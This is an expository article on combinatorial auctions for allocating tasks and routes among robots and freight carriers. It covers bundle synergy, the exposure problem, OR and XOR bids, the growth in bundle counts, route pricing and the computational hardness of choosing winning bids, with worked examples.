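# Combinatorial auctions for sharing out tasks and routes, and the cost of too many bundles

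## Why agents bid on groups of tasks

In a combinatorial auction, a bidder can name one price for a whole set of items instead of a separate price for each. *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022) surveys auctions of this kind that governments and firms have run, including sales of radio spectrum and purchases of bus services, school meals and trucking. Robotics researchers also use them to divide places to visit among a team of robots. In all these cases, the value of an item or the cost of a task depends on what else the bidder gets. For example, a truck that already delivers to one town can serve the next town down the road for little more. But the number of possible sets roughly doubles with every item added, so a bidder has seven sets to price with three tasks and more than a billion with thirty. Much of the research on combinatorial auctions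 is therefore about how to keep most of the gain from bids on sets while pricing, sending and comparing only a few of them.

Tasks are usually allocated through a reverse auction, in which the auctioneer has work to hand out, the bidders offer to do it, and low bids win. The auctioneer might be a manufacturer with freight to ship or a computer that coordinates robots. The bidders, called agents, might be trucks, haulage companies or the robots themselves. A task is one indivisible piece of work, such as a city to visit or a load to carry, and a bundle is a set of tasks under a single bid. Each agent's costs are private. They depend on its location and its other work, which the auctioneer learns about only through the bids. The auctioneer then picks the combination of bids with the lowest total that assigns every task exactly once. This step is called winner determination. Efficiency measures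 how close the resulting allocation comes to the lowest possible total cost, or to the highest possible total value in a selling auction.

### Three cities on a line

A small example shows the benefit of bidding on bundles. Three cities, P, Q and R, lie along a straight road at positions 4, 5 and 7. Agent A starts at 0 and agent B at 12. An agent's cost is the distance it drives, and agents do not return home after their last visit. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues use the same rule for the robots in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*. The table lists each agent's cost and synergy for each of the seven bundles. Synergy is the sum of the costs of doing the tasks separately minus the cost of doing them together.

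| Bundle | A's cost | A's synergy | B's cost | B's synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | – | 8 | – |
| Q | 5 | – | 7 | – |
| R | 7 | – | 5 | – |
| P, Q | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| P, R | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Q, R | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| P, Q, R | 7 | 9 | 8 | 12 |

Suppose first that the auctioneer holds a separate auction for each city, and each agent bids the cost of a trip to that city alone. A wins P with a bid of 4 against 8, and Q with 5 against 7. B wins R with 5 against 7. A then drives to Q by way of P at a cost of 5, and B drives to R at a cost of 5, for a total of 10. The winning bids add up to 14, which is more than the total cost because A's bids for P and Q both include the same first four miles.

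If both agents bid on all seven bundles, the auctioneer can use the bids to work out the cost of each of the eight ways to divide the three cities. The cheapest gives all three cities to A for 7. Giving all three to B costs 8, and the division that the separate auctions produced comes third, at 10. The separate auctions went wrong on R. A bid 7 for it, which is A's true cost of going to R alone, but if A is already going to Q, it needs only 2 more to reach R. A can't express this in a bid on R alone, because the extra cost is 2 only if A also wins Q.

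Here the separate auctions lead to 10 units of driving when 7 would be enough. Koenig and colleagues prove that, across layouts, the ratio between the two totals has no upper limit. Which division is better depends on the auctioneer's goal, though. Under the division that totals 10, both agents finish after driving 5. When A does everything, R has to wait until A has driven 7. An auctioneer who cared most about the makespan, the time at which the last agent finishes, would therefore prefer the division with more total driving.

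### Positive and negative synergy

All the synergies in the table are positive, because visiting cities together costs either agent less than visiting them on separate trips. Synergy can also be negative, and bids on single tasks capture neither kind. Koenig and colleagues give the example of a robot with one target 2 steps to its left, another 2 steps to its right and a third 3 steps to its right. The robot can reach both targets on the right in 3 steps, although the separate distances sum to 5. Visiting the nearest target on each side takes 6 steps, although the separate distances sum to 4, because the robot has to double back.

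Road freight has the same structure, which economists call economies of scope. Sheffi (2004), in *Combinatorial Auctions in the Procurement of Transportation Services*, imagines a carrier that already hauls ten loads a week from Atlanta to St. Louis. A shipper offers it ten more on the same route and expects a volume discount. The carrier may refuse, or even ask for a higher rate, because even more of its trucks and drivers would be stranded in St. Louis with nothing to carry back. It might well give the discount for ten loads from St. Louis to Atlanta. The rate a carrier can charge for a lane, meaning a one-way movement between two places, depends on the other lanes it holds.

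Sheffi also illustrates the loss with prices. Two carriers, QUIK and FAST, bid on four lanes among Nashville, Columbus and Charlotte. When each lane is awarded separately, QUIK wins three at $500, $500 and $475 a load, and FAST wins the lane from Columbus to Charlotte at $500, for a total of $1,975. QUIK needed that lane to complete a loop, so neither carrier ends up with a balanced set. When package bids are allowed, QUIK offers the loop from Nashville to Columbus to Charlotte and back for $1,325, compared with $1,525 for its separate bids on those lanes. With QUIK's $475 bid for the remaining lane, the shipper pays $1,800, about 9 percent less. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning led Sears to let carriers bid on combinations of lanes in 1993. Ledyard, Olson and colleagues (2002) describe that auction in *The First Use of a Combined-Value Auction for Transportation Services*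 and explain that a firm's price for the run from Chicago to Los Angeles depends critically on what it has already committed to carry in the other direction.

### The exposure problem

An agent could try to build the synergy into its bids on single cities. In the line example, A might split its cost of 7 along the road and bid 4 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R. Suppose the auctioneer pays each winner what it bid. Against B alone, A wins all three cities and earns exactly what the drive costs. But if a third agent, C, stands at 3 and bids its separate costs of 1 for P, 2 for Q and 4 for R, then C wins P. A wins Q and R and is paid 3, but its drive still costs 7.

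This is the exposure problem. An agent that bids item by item in the hope of winning a group may win only part of it, at prices that made sense only for the whole group. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues describe the equivalent in a selling auction, where a bidder may pay more for an incomplete set than that set is worth. A can protect itself by bidding 4, 5 and 7, but then it loses R to B and the allocation is no longer efficient. A single bid of 7 for the bundle of all three removes the dilemma, because the auctioneer must accept the whole offer or none of it. If C makes a better offer, A loses but is no worse off than before.

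Single-item auctions leave bidders unsure which combinations they will win, whether the auctions run one after another or all at once. Sandholm explains in *eMediator* that when items are sold in sequence, a bidder has to guess which ones it will win later. That depends on what the others will bid, which in turn depends on their guesses about everybody else. Nobody can work this through with a reasonable number of items, and bidders often fail to get the combinations they want and end up with ones they do not. When all the auctions are open at once, the standing bids give some hint of how each will end. Sandholm judges that this reduces the problem but does not remove it.

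The auctioneer could instead group P, Q and R into one lot itself. This works in the line example because the cheapest plan gives all three tasks to one agent. But if the agents had started at 3 and 8, the cheapest plan would have sent A to P and Q for 2 and B to R for 1, for a total of 3, while a single lot would have cost 4. The best grouping depends on where the agents are, which the auctioneer does not know. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues add that bidders may want different packages, in which case no single set of lots can suit them all.

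### OR bids and XOR bids

Once an agent may submit several bids, the auction needs a rule about how many of them can win. Under OR, an agent may win any number of its bids as long as they do not overlap. Under XOR, it may win at most one. The choice matters when synergy is negative. If the robot with a target 2 steps away on each side submits OR bids of 2 for each target, the auctioneer can accept both and expect a cost of 4, but the robot has to travel 6. Adding a bid of 6 for the pair does not help, because the auctioneer will always prefer the two cheaper bids. Sandholm gives an example with a buyer who offers 5 for one item, 4 for another and 7 for both. Under OR, the auctioneer can charge 9 for the two. Under XOR, an auctioneer that gives both to one agent must use that agent's price for the pair, and an agent can express any pattern of costs by listing a price for every bundle.

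With positive synergy, OR is harmless, since an agent that wins two bids at once finds the combined work cheaper than the two prices assumed. A's costs on the line have this property, so A could submit its bids under either rule. In real freight, both kinds of synergy occur. Ledyard and colleagues report that many carriers in the Sears auction wanted to offer one group of lanes for, say, $100 or a different group for $120, but not both. The auction didn't let them express this, so they added the same small, cheap lane to both groups and bid $101 and $121. Since only one carrier could win each lane, the two bids could not both succeed. The trick raised Sears's cost for the small lane that bidders used as the link. De Vries and Vohra (2000), in *Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a cleaner version that links the bids with a dummy item, which exists only on paper.

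### One team or many firms

So far we have assumed that agents bid their true costs. Whether that is safe depends on who owns them. In a team of robots, one party designs both the auction and the way each robot values its tasks. Koenig and colleagues point out that auction theory's concerns about strategic bidding then do not arise, and the auction is simply a way to compute a good plan. The robots work out their own costs in parallel, and each sends a few numbers instead of everything it knows about the terrain. Researchers call these cooperative auctions, as in the overview paper *Progress on Agent Coordination with Cooperative Auctions*.

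Haulage companies are self-interested agents, so each bids to raise its own profit and may misreport its costs. If A were such a company, it could ask for 7.90 for the three cities and beat B's 8. The auctioneer would pay more, but the work would still go to the agent with the lower cost. If A guessed wrong about B and asked for 8.50, B would win, and the work would cost 8 instead of 7. The right payment rule can remove A's reason to inflate its bid, but it requires more computation.

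Auctions among cooperating machines go back to Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), which set out a way for the processors in a network to share work without central control. A processor with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Idle processors rank the announcements they have heard and bid on one that suits them. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may split the task and become a manager itself. The bids carried no prices. In Smith's main example, a simulated network of sensors that tracks vehicles, a bid gave the bidder's position and a list of its sensors, and the manager chose a set of bidders that covered its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Each bid answered a single announcement, so a processor could not offer to take two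 tasks on the condition that it got both.

Offers with that condition came from sales among competing buyers, where they were used before there was a theory of them. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues trace the practice back to November 1922, when an auction of 70 residential sites in Alameda, California, allowed bids on single sites and on the whole property. The winning bids for single sites totaled $164,243.50, but after an appeal, a bid of $350,000 for the whole property won.

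The formal version came sixty years later, with runway slots. Since 1968 the US aviation regulator had capped landings and take-offs at four crowded airports, including La Guardia and O'Hare. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin (1982) observed in *A Combinatorial Auction Mechanism for Airport Time Slot Allocation* that an airline's demand for a take-off slot at one airport is tied to its demand for a landing slot at the next. Other economists had proposed a separate auction at each airport, followed by a market in which airlines could trade mismatched slots. Rassenti and colleagues instead proposed that airlines submit sealed bids on sets of slots that made up whole flights. An airline could also state the largest number of its packages that the auctioneer might accept, and a limit of one made its bids XOR. An algorithm then found the combination of packages with the highest total value and set prices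 for individual slots. It used these prices to work out what each winner owed, which was never more than its bid. Rassenti and colleagues compared this design with separate slot auctions in laboratory experiments where participants bid for real money.

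## How many bundles there are, and what it takes to price one

An airline in Rassenti and colleagues' design could bid on the handful of slot packages that matched its flights. An agent that wants to give the auctioneer its full costs has to price every possible bundle. Each of the m tasks can be either in a bundle or out of it, which gives 2^m selections, or 2^m − 1 bundles after excluding the empty one. For the three cities on the line, that is 8 − 1 = 7 bundles, one for each row of the cost table.

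Suppose the auctioneer sets a size limit of k tasks per bid. The number of bundles with exactly j of the m tasks is C(m, j) = m!/(j!(m − j)!), because there are m!/(m − j)! ways to pick j tasks in order, and each bundle appears j! times among them, once for each order. The total under the limit is C(m, 1) + C(m, 2) + … + C(m, k). With ten tasks and a limit of two, this is 10 + 45 = 55.

| Tasks | At most 2 per bundle | At most 3 per bundle | No limit |
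|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | about 1.1 × 10^15 |

Doubling the tasks from ten to twenty multiplies the number of possible bundles by about four if bundles are limited to two tasks, and by about eight if they are limited to three. Without a limit, the number of bundles roughly squares. A truck's capacity rules out many of the larger bundles, but if a truck can take at most ten of fifty loads, there are still about 13.4 billion possible bundles.

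### Sets, sequences and splits

Some robotics papers describe the growth as factorial, which is faster still. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (Dahlquist, Velhal and Nikolakopoulos, 2026) defines a bundle as an ordered set of tasks, so doing P then Q is a different bundle from doing Q then P. Ten tasks give 10 + 10 × 9 + 10 × 9 × 8 + … = 9,864,100 ordered bundles, compared with 1,023 if order is ignored.

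The agent needs to bid only once on each set of tasks, at the cost of the best order. On the line, agent A can visit P, Q and R in six orders, which cost 7, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 11. An auctioneer minimizing cost will never take A's offer at 9 when A offers the same three visits for 7. One bid per set is also enough in the auction that Dahlquist and colleagues design, where the reward for a bundle depends only on how many tasks it contains. The order would matter if the auctioneer cared when each task was finished. Otherwise, the agent's work grows factorially only if it finds its best route by trying every order, and there are faster methods.

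There are n^m ways to split m tasks among n agents, because each task can go to any agent. In the line example, two agents and three cities gave eight splits. Five agents and twenty tasks give about 9.5 × 10^13, but nobody has to price each one. Each agent prices its own 1,048,575 bundles, and the auctioneer can work out the cost of any split by adding up five bids.

Papers sometimes count splits with Stirling numbers, which give the number of ways to divide m items into q non-empty groups. They follow the rule Z(m, q) = q × Z(m − 1, q) + Z(m − 1, q − 1), because the last item either joins one of the q existing groups or forms its own. Schneider, Balas and colleagues, in *Evaluating auction-based task allocation in multi-robot teams*, use such a number for the allocations of m targets to n robots. For the three robots and eight targets in their experiments, it comes to 966. This is too low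 because it ignores which robot gets which group, although the robots start in different places, and leaves out allocations in which a robot gets nothing. Such allocations occurred in their own trials. When the robots started close together and the auctioneer sold all the targets at once, two of the three robots never moved. The full count is 3^8 = 6,561.

Stirling numbers do fit the problem in Sandholm's (2002) *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions*. His auctioneer keeps only the best bid for each bundle and lets an agent win several bundles, so choosing the groups also determines who gets them. Adding up Z(m, q) over every possible number of groups q gives 15 ways to divide four items and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Sandholm says that checking every division is practical only up to about a dozen items.

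### The best route through one bundle

To price a bundle of cities, an agent first has to find the shortest route through them. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, and it is NP-hard, so no known method can solve it for every map in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of cities. Trying every order means checking 6 routes for three cities and 3,628,800 for ten.

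A better exact method, which Bellman and also Held and Karp published in 1962, builds long routes from short ones. UC Irvine's *Exact TSP algorithm* describes how the method finds, for every subset of cities and every city v in it, the shortest path that starts at the agent's location, covers the subset and ends at v. To find the shortest path through P, Q and R that ends at R, agent A compares two options. Its shortest path through P and Q that ends at P has length 6, and continuing to R adds 3, for a total of 9. Its shortest path through P and Q that ends at Q has length 5, and continuing to R adds 2, for a total of 7. A keeps the second path and can discard the longer one, because the order of the earlier cities doesn't affect the rest of the route.

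The original problem ends with a return to the start, and an agent that stays at its last city leaves that step out. MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* gives the running time as proportional to n²2ⁿ and the memory as proportional to n2ⁿ. The method is useful in an auction because its table covers every subset, so one run prices every bundle. For twenty cities, this takes about 100 million comparisons and ten million stored numbers, which an ordinary computer can manage in about a second. For thirty, it takes over 200 billion comparisons and 16 billion stored numbers. Limiting bundles to k cities also shortens the run, because the agent can stop once it has covered the subsets of that size.

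Route length is a fairly simple cost. Parkes (2006), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, points out that valuing even a single bundle can be difficult, and gives airport slots as an example. To value one combination of slots, an airline has to work out a schedule, the marketing for it and the expected revenue. There is no reason to think that one such calculation would also give the value of every other combination.

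### Inserting a city into a known route

An agent can avoid most of the work of pricing a bundle if it accepts a good route instead of the best one. Koenig and colleagues suggest cheapest insertion for robots that need approximate bids quickly. The agent starts from a route it already has, tries the new city in every position, and keeps the position that adds the least distance. Placing city t between a and b adds c(a, t) + c(t, b) − c(a, b), where c is the distance between two places, so each trial needs only three distances.

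The result is an estimate of the agent's marginal cost, which is how much its cost rises when it takes on one more task. *Consensus-Based Dynamic Task Allocation for Multi-Robot System Considering Payloads Consumption* (2024) writes it as the minimum, over all positions n, of S(p ⊕ₙ {j}) − S(p). Here p is the robot's current route, S is the cost of a route, and ⊕ₙ inserts task j at position n. Building a ten-city route this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 trials.

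The estimated price of a bundle can be too high, and it depends on the order in which the agent adds the cities, because the agent never rearranges those already on the route. Suppose an agent considers a city 4 miles to its west, then one 3 miles to its east, then one 6 miles to its east. After the first two, its best route goes east and then west, for 3 + 7 = 10 miles. The third city adds the least distance at the eastern end of that route, which brings the total to 6 + 10 = 16. Going west first would have taken 4 + 10 = 14, and the agent would have found that route if it had considered the two eastern cities first. If it bids 16, it loses to a rival that bids 15, even though it could have done the work in 14.

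Insertion can also build a single large bundle with little computation. Suppose an agent may take up to ten of fifty customers, as in *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022). If it tries every remaining customer in every position and adds the best one each time, it makes 2,420 trials. The 2022 method scores a set of tasks without storing a route, so it has no positions to try and needs only 455 trials, but each score has to take every order of the tasks into account. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compares three allocation methods for robots, one of which still builds its bundles by insertion. In each case the agent finishes with one bundle and its price, and learns almost nothing about the other possible bundles, of which there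 are 13.4 billion in the ten-of-fifty example.

### Finding the distances on a map

All of these methods need the distances between places. A truck can look them up, but a robot in a cave or an office building has to search its map for a path around the obstacles. It needs one path from its starting point to each task and one between each pair of tasks, or 55 for ten tasks and 1,275 for fifty. These numbers match the table's column for bundles of at most two tasks, because each path corresponds to a single task or a pair. The number of searches therefore grows much more slowly than the number of bundles, provided the robot keeps the results. Dahlquist and colleagues' robots store each path's cost in a lookup table. With ten tasks, 256 different bundles contain any given pair, and one search finds the path between those two tasks for all 256.

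On a small map, the searches add little to the total time. In Schneider and colleagues' simulated office, the robots planned their paths with A*, a standard search method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Auctioning eight targets one at a time took about a second, and the robots then needed four to seven minutes to visit them.

In *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing*, Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008) note that earlier experiments had used maps as small as 51 × 51 cells and had ignored the computation needed to find paths. With five robots and 50 targets, they found that planning took more than 40 times as long on 600 × 600 maps as on 100 × 100 maps. To reduce this time, they propose FastBid for auctions that sell one target per round, where each robot bids the shortest distance from any place it already holds to any unsold target.

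FastBid reduces the searching in three ways. A robot keeps many searches open at once and always extends the most promising, so it can stop as soon as one reaches a target. The auctioneer also announces the second-best bid of the previous round, if that bid was for a different target. That bid still stands in the new round, so a robot can give up on any path that has become longer than it. The robot also searches a coarser map, which merges groups of up to four adjacent cells into one. Coarsening makes the distances less accurate but never makes a reachable target look unreachable.

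Kishimoto and Sturtevant report that on 800 × 800 maps the coarsest version was about a hundred times faster, and that routes were only a few percent longer at a suitable level of coarsening. Searches on the full map sometimes ran out of memory at that size. Among the versions they plot for these maps, average planning time falls from 2.7 to 0.07 seconds while total distance rises by 1 percent. Ignoring obstacles and using near-straight-line distances was faster still, but on the largest maps it made the longest single route 34 percent longer.

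The robots in these tests did not share path computations, since sharing would have meant more messages. They also did not bid on bundles, and only part of the saving would carry over if they did. A coarser map reduces the computation in every search, however the result is used. But stopping early works only because a robot in a single-target round needs just its lowest bid, while a robot that has to work out a bid for every bundle needs all the distances.

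### Pricing, sending and choosing

Faster methods for computing paths and routes reduce the work of making a bid, but the agent still has to send its bids and the auctioneer has to compare them. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2019) list bid generation, bid communication and winner determination as separate burdens. Which becomes unmanageable first depends on the setting.

With five robots and twenty tasks, each robot can price all its bundles in about a second if it already knows the distances. If everyone has agreed on the order of the bundles in advance, a robot can send its prices as a plain list of about four megabytes, which is small for an office network but large for a weak radio link. The auctioneer then has to find the cheapest of 9.5 × 10^13 splits, which is itself an NP-hard problem. With fifty tasks, each robot's list would be about 4.5 petabytes. An airline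 bidding on twenty slots would have trouble before it sent any prices, because valuing every combination would take two years even at one minute each.

A remedy for one of these burdens may do nothing for the others. Parkes argues that better algorithms for choosing winners are worthless if the bidders can't work out what to bid. A compact bidding language can shorten the messages, though no language keeps them short for every pattern of costs. The bidder also still has to value the bundles before describing them. Some remedies just move the work to someone else. A robot whose costs depend only on distance could send its position instead of a million prices, but then the auctioneer would have to plan every robot's route, and would need to know the terrain as well as the robots do.

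Bidding on single tasks reduces all three burdens. *Auction-based and Distributed Optimization Approaches for Scheduling Observations in Satellite Constellations* (2021) describes this as the classical way to avoid the work of valuing bundles and choosing winners when satellites divide up requests for images. With twenty tasks, each agent works out and sends only twenty prices, but the bids no longer reflect any synergy between tasks, as in the separate auctions for the three cities on the line.

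## Choosing the winning bids

If agents bid only on single tasks, the auctioneer only has to take the lowest bid for each task. Bids on bundles overlap, so accepting one bid rules out every other bid that includes any of the same tasks, and a bid that looks cheap may block a better combination.

De Vries and Vohra write the choice as an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. In a selling auction, let b(S) be the highest bid for bundle S, and let x(S) be 1 if the auctioneer accepts that bid and 0 if not. The program maximizes the sum of b(S) × x(S) over all bundles. For each item, the x(S) of the bundles containing it must add up to at most 1, so that no item is sold twice.

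An auctioneer that buys work uses the lowest bid c(S) for each bundle and minimizes the sum of c(S) × x(S). For each task, the x(S) of the bundles that contain it must now add up to exactly 1, because someone has to do the task. If an agent can skip a task that another agent has already done, the condition can be "at least 1".

Under OR bids, the program needs only one variable per bundle, since only the best bid on each bundle can matter. Under XOR bids, it needs a variable for each combination of agent and bundle, and a constraint that each agent's variables add up to at most 1.

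For the three cities on the line, the program for buying work is:

minimize 4x(P) + 5x(Q) + 5x(R) + 5x(PQ) + 7x(PR) + 7x(QR) + 7x(PQR)

- for P: x(P) + x(PQ) + x(PR) + x(PQR) = 1
- for Q: x(Q) + x(PQ) + x(QR) + x(PQR) = 1
- for R: x(R) + x(PR) + x(QR) + x(PQR) = 1

Only five choices meet all three conditions. Three single bids cost 14 in total. A pair and a single cost 10, 11 or 12, depending on the pair. The bundle of all three costs 7, the lowest total, so A gets everything.

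### Why no fast method is known

When the auctioneer is selling, this program is the weighted set packing problem, which is to choose non-overlapping sets with the largest total weight. Each bid is a set of items, and its price is the set's weight.

Buying work can take the same form if every task has a separate bid. The auctioneer replaces each bundle's price with its saving, which is how much less it costs than the lowest separate bids for the same tasks. In the line example, the separate bids total 14 and the bundle of all three tasks saves 7. The plan with the largest total saving is the cheapest.

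Weighted set packing is NP-hard, and Lehmann, Müller and Sandholm (2006), in *The Winner Determination Problem*, show that it stays NP-hard even when the bids are very simple. They start from another NP-hard problem, picking as many points as possible from a network so that no two are linked. Each link becomes an item, and each point becomes a bidder who offers 1 for all the links attached to it. Two bids overlap exactly when their points are linked, so the most the auctioneer can earn equals the largest number of points with no links among them. A fast method for choosing winners would therefore solve the network problem too. The network problem is still hard when every point has exactly three links, so choosing winners is hard even when each bidder makes one bid, every bid covers three items at the same price, and only two bidders want any given item.

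The auctioneer might settle for a good combination of bids instead of the best one. A quick way to find one is to rank the bids by some measure of attractiveness and accept them in that order, skipping any that overlap a bid already accepted. The result depends heavily on the ranking. Suppose one bidder offers 1.01 for all of 100 items, while 100 others each offer 1 for a different item. If the auctioneer ranks bids by total price, the 1.01 bid wins and the auctioneer forgoes 100. Ranking by price per item avoids that mistake, but it puts an offer of 1.01 for one item ahead of an offer of 100 for all of them.

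A compromise is to rank bids by price divided by the square root of the number of items in the bid. With m items for sale, this rule always earns at least 1/√m of the highest possible total, which is a tenth for 100 items. This guarantee can hardly be improved in general. Halldórsson and colleagues proved a result, which Sandholm applies to auctions, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within a factor of m^(1/2 − ε) of the highest, for any ε above zero, unless NP = ZPP. Randomized algorithms could then solve every problem in NP quickly without ever giving a wrong answer, which few researchers believe. Sandholm considered such guarantees of little use in an auction, since even a factor of 2 might mean losing half the revenue.

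### Searching only the bids that arrived

These results describe the worst case, and two exact approaches work well on many actual auctions. One is dynamic programming, which finds the best outcome for every set of tasks, starting with the smallest sets. The best outcome for a set is either a single bid for all of it or the sum of the best outcomes for two smaller parts, which the auctioneer has already worked out. This takes on the order of 3^m steps for m tasks, or about 3.5 billion for twenty. In the previous section's example of five robots and twenty tasks, the auctioneer therefore does not have to check all 9.5 × 10^13 splits. If each robot may win only one bundle, the auctioneer can add the robots one at a time, which takes about 3.5 billion steps per robot. Sandholm put the practical limit of dynamic programming at 20 to 30 items.

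Dynamic programming takes the same number of steps no matter how few bids there are. With 100 items, everyone on Earth could submit a bid every second for the lifetime of the universe without covering all the bundles, so most bundles never receive a bid. Sandholm's algorithm is faster because it considers only the bundles that do.

The algorithm first removes bids that can never be needed. For example, it removes a $10 bid for items 1 to 4 if others offer $4 for items 1 and 3 and $7 for items 2 and 4. It also splits the bids into groups that have no items in common and solves each group separately. If no one bids on an item alone, it adds a bid of zero for that item, which lets the seller keep it. If the bids are $5 for item 2 and $3 for items 1 and 2 together, the seller earns the most by selling item 2 alone and keeping item 1.

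The search then takes the lowest-numbered item that is still free and tries each bid that includes it and does not overlap the bids accepted so far. After each choice, it moves on to the next free item. Because the numbering fixes the order, the search considers each combination of bids only once. The algorithm stores the bids in a tree that branches on whether a bid includes item 1, then item 2, and so on, so it can skip all the bids that include a sold item without checking them one by one.

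The algorithm saves time mainly by abandoning bad combinations early. For each unassigned item, the algorithm finds the highest price per item among the bids that include that item. Adding these prices gives an upper limit on the revenue from the unassigned items. If the total of the accepted bids plus this limit is below a target, the algorithm abandons that branch. The target starts very high, and if no combination reaches it, the algorithm lowers it by at least 5 percent and starts again. This method was about a hundred times faster than a search that follows each branch to its end.

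The same method works in reverse for the line example. The lowest price per city is 7/3 for each of P, Q and R, from A's bid of 7 for all three, so no plan can cost less than 7. The search starts with P, which is in four bids:

| Bid that includes P | Price | Least cost of the remaining cities | Least total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| P, Q | 5 | 2.33 | 7.33 |
| P, R | 7 | 2.33 | 9.33 |
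| P | 4 | 4.67 | 8.67 |

The bid for all three gives a complete plan at 7. None of the other branches can match it, so the search ends there.

Sandholm tested the program around 2000 on a 450 MHz workstation with artificial bids. With 25 items and three items per bid, it examined 35,000 to 40,000 partial combinations a second. With 400 items and 2,000 much longer bids, the rate dropped to 12 a second, but these auctions were still easier to solve. Each long bid uses up many items, so only a few fit together and the search stays shallow. A limit on bid size may therefore help the auctioneer less than the drop in the number of bids suggests, because the short bids that remain are the kind that took this search longest.

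In the worst case, the number of complete combinations in the search is (n/m)^m, where n is the number of bids and m is the number of items. That is 10^50 for 500 bids on 50 items. But if the number of items is fixed, the work grows only as a fixed power of the number of bids. Sandholm considered this desirable because an auctioneer chooses how many items to sell but usually can't control how many bids arrive.

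### How today's solvers fare

General integer-programming solvers also search and abandon branches, but they get their limits from a linear program, which is the same problem without the whole-number condition, so the auctioneer may accept half a bid. If the auctioneer in the example of cities on a line allows at most two cities per bid, the lowest prices per city are 2.5 for P, 2.5 for Q and 3.5 for R. Sandholm's method therefore gives a lower limit of 8.5 on the cost of any plan. The linear program accepts half of each of the three pair bids, which covers every city exactly once for 9.5. This solution is not a usable plan, because nobody can carry out half a bid, but it gives a lower limit closer to the true cost.

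A solver can improve the limit further by adding conditions that every real plan meets. Any two of the three pair bids share a city, so at most one can win. With this condition, the linear program accepts A's bid for P and Q and B's bid for R in full, for a total of 10, and the solver has the answer without trying any branches.

In 2006, Lehmann and colleagues wrote that programs designed for auctions were generally much faster than commercial solvers. General solvers are now the standard that new methods have to beat. *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions* (2026) compares five kinds of neural network with Gurobi, a commercial solver. The networks did not beat Gurobi in these tests, which included auctions from the Combinatorial Auction Test Suite (CATS), a widely used generator of artificial bids.

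The same work found that a program can use 20 features of an auction to predict how much value a greedy method will lose, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. A system that used such predictions to choose between a greedy method and a neural network came within 0.51 percent of the best value on a mixed set of auctions.

The time needed to find an exact solution varies widely. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) measured how long it takes to compute VCG payments for CATS auctions, which requires choosing the winners once with all the bidders and again with each of them removed in turn. The typical time was 2.7 seconds, but the slowest auction took 608.5 seconds. In a set that included auctions with 1,000 bids, the slowest took almost five and a half hours.

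### Pairs, triples and bundles with a pattern

If choosing the winners would take too long, the auctioneer can restrict which bundles agents may bid on. In *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions* (1998), Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad worked out which restrictions make the winners easy to choose.

A computer can find the winning bids quickly if every bid covers at most two items. Each item becomes a point in a graph, and each bid on a pair becomes a line between two points. A bid on a single item becomes a line from that item to an extra point of its own. The winning bids are the set of lines with the highest total price in which no two lines share an endpoint. Finding them is the maximum-weight matching problem, which a computer can solve in about m³ steps for m items, or 125,000 steps for 50 items.

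When buying work, the auctioneer uses savings as the weights. On the line, the pair P and Q saves 4 compared with separate bids, P and R saves 2, and Q and R saves 3. Any two of these pairs share a city, so the auctioneer can accept only one. It picks P and Q, which saves the most, and pays 14 − 4 = 10. The limit makes the choice simpler but less efficient, since the best plan without it costs 7.

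The method stops working when bids can cover three items, because such a bid doesn't correspond to a line between two points. Choosing winners is then NP-hard, even if every bid has the same price.

Even with large bundles, the winning bids can still be easy to find if any two bundles are either separate or one inside the other. This is the case when agents may bid only on single addresses, whole streets, whole districts or the entire city. For each street, the auctioneer compares the best bid for the whole street with the total of the best bids for its addresses and keeps the cheaper option. It does the same for each district, using the street results, and then for the city. This takes about m² steps.

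Choosing the winning bids is also easy when every bundle is a run of neighbors in a row. Rothkopf and colleagues give the example of land along a shoreline, where buyers mostly want adjacent parcels. Fifty parcels have 1,275 such bundles, which is the same as the number of singles and pairs, but these bundles come in every size up to all fifty. The auctioneer works along the row and, for each parcel, finds the best way to sell everything up to that point. To do this, the auctioneer considers each bundle that could end there and adds its highest bid to the best total already found for the parcels before it.

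The line example also fits this pattern. The lowest price for P is 4, and for P and Q it is 5, because the pair bid is lower than the separate bids of 4 + 5 = 9. For all three cities, the whole row costs 7, P followed by the pair Q and R costs 4 + 7 = 11, and the pair P and Q followed by R costs 5 + 5 = 10. The lowest price is therefore 7, and the auctioneer never needs a bid for P and R without Q.

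De Vries and Vohra explain why these cases are also easy for solvers. When each bundle is a stretch of a row, the linear program always has a best solution made up of whole bids, so the solver doesn't have to deal with fractions. Choosing the winners is also easy when the items are places on a road network without loops and each bundle is a connected part of it. But real road networks have loops, and a truck's best set of loads may not form a connected area.

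### One bundle per agent

The favorable result for pairs depends on OR bids, which let an agent win several bids at once. Limiting each bid to two tasks therefore doesn't limit an agent's workload, and one truck could win 25 pairs. If the truck can carry only two loads, the auctioneer has to make sure that it wins at most one bid.

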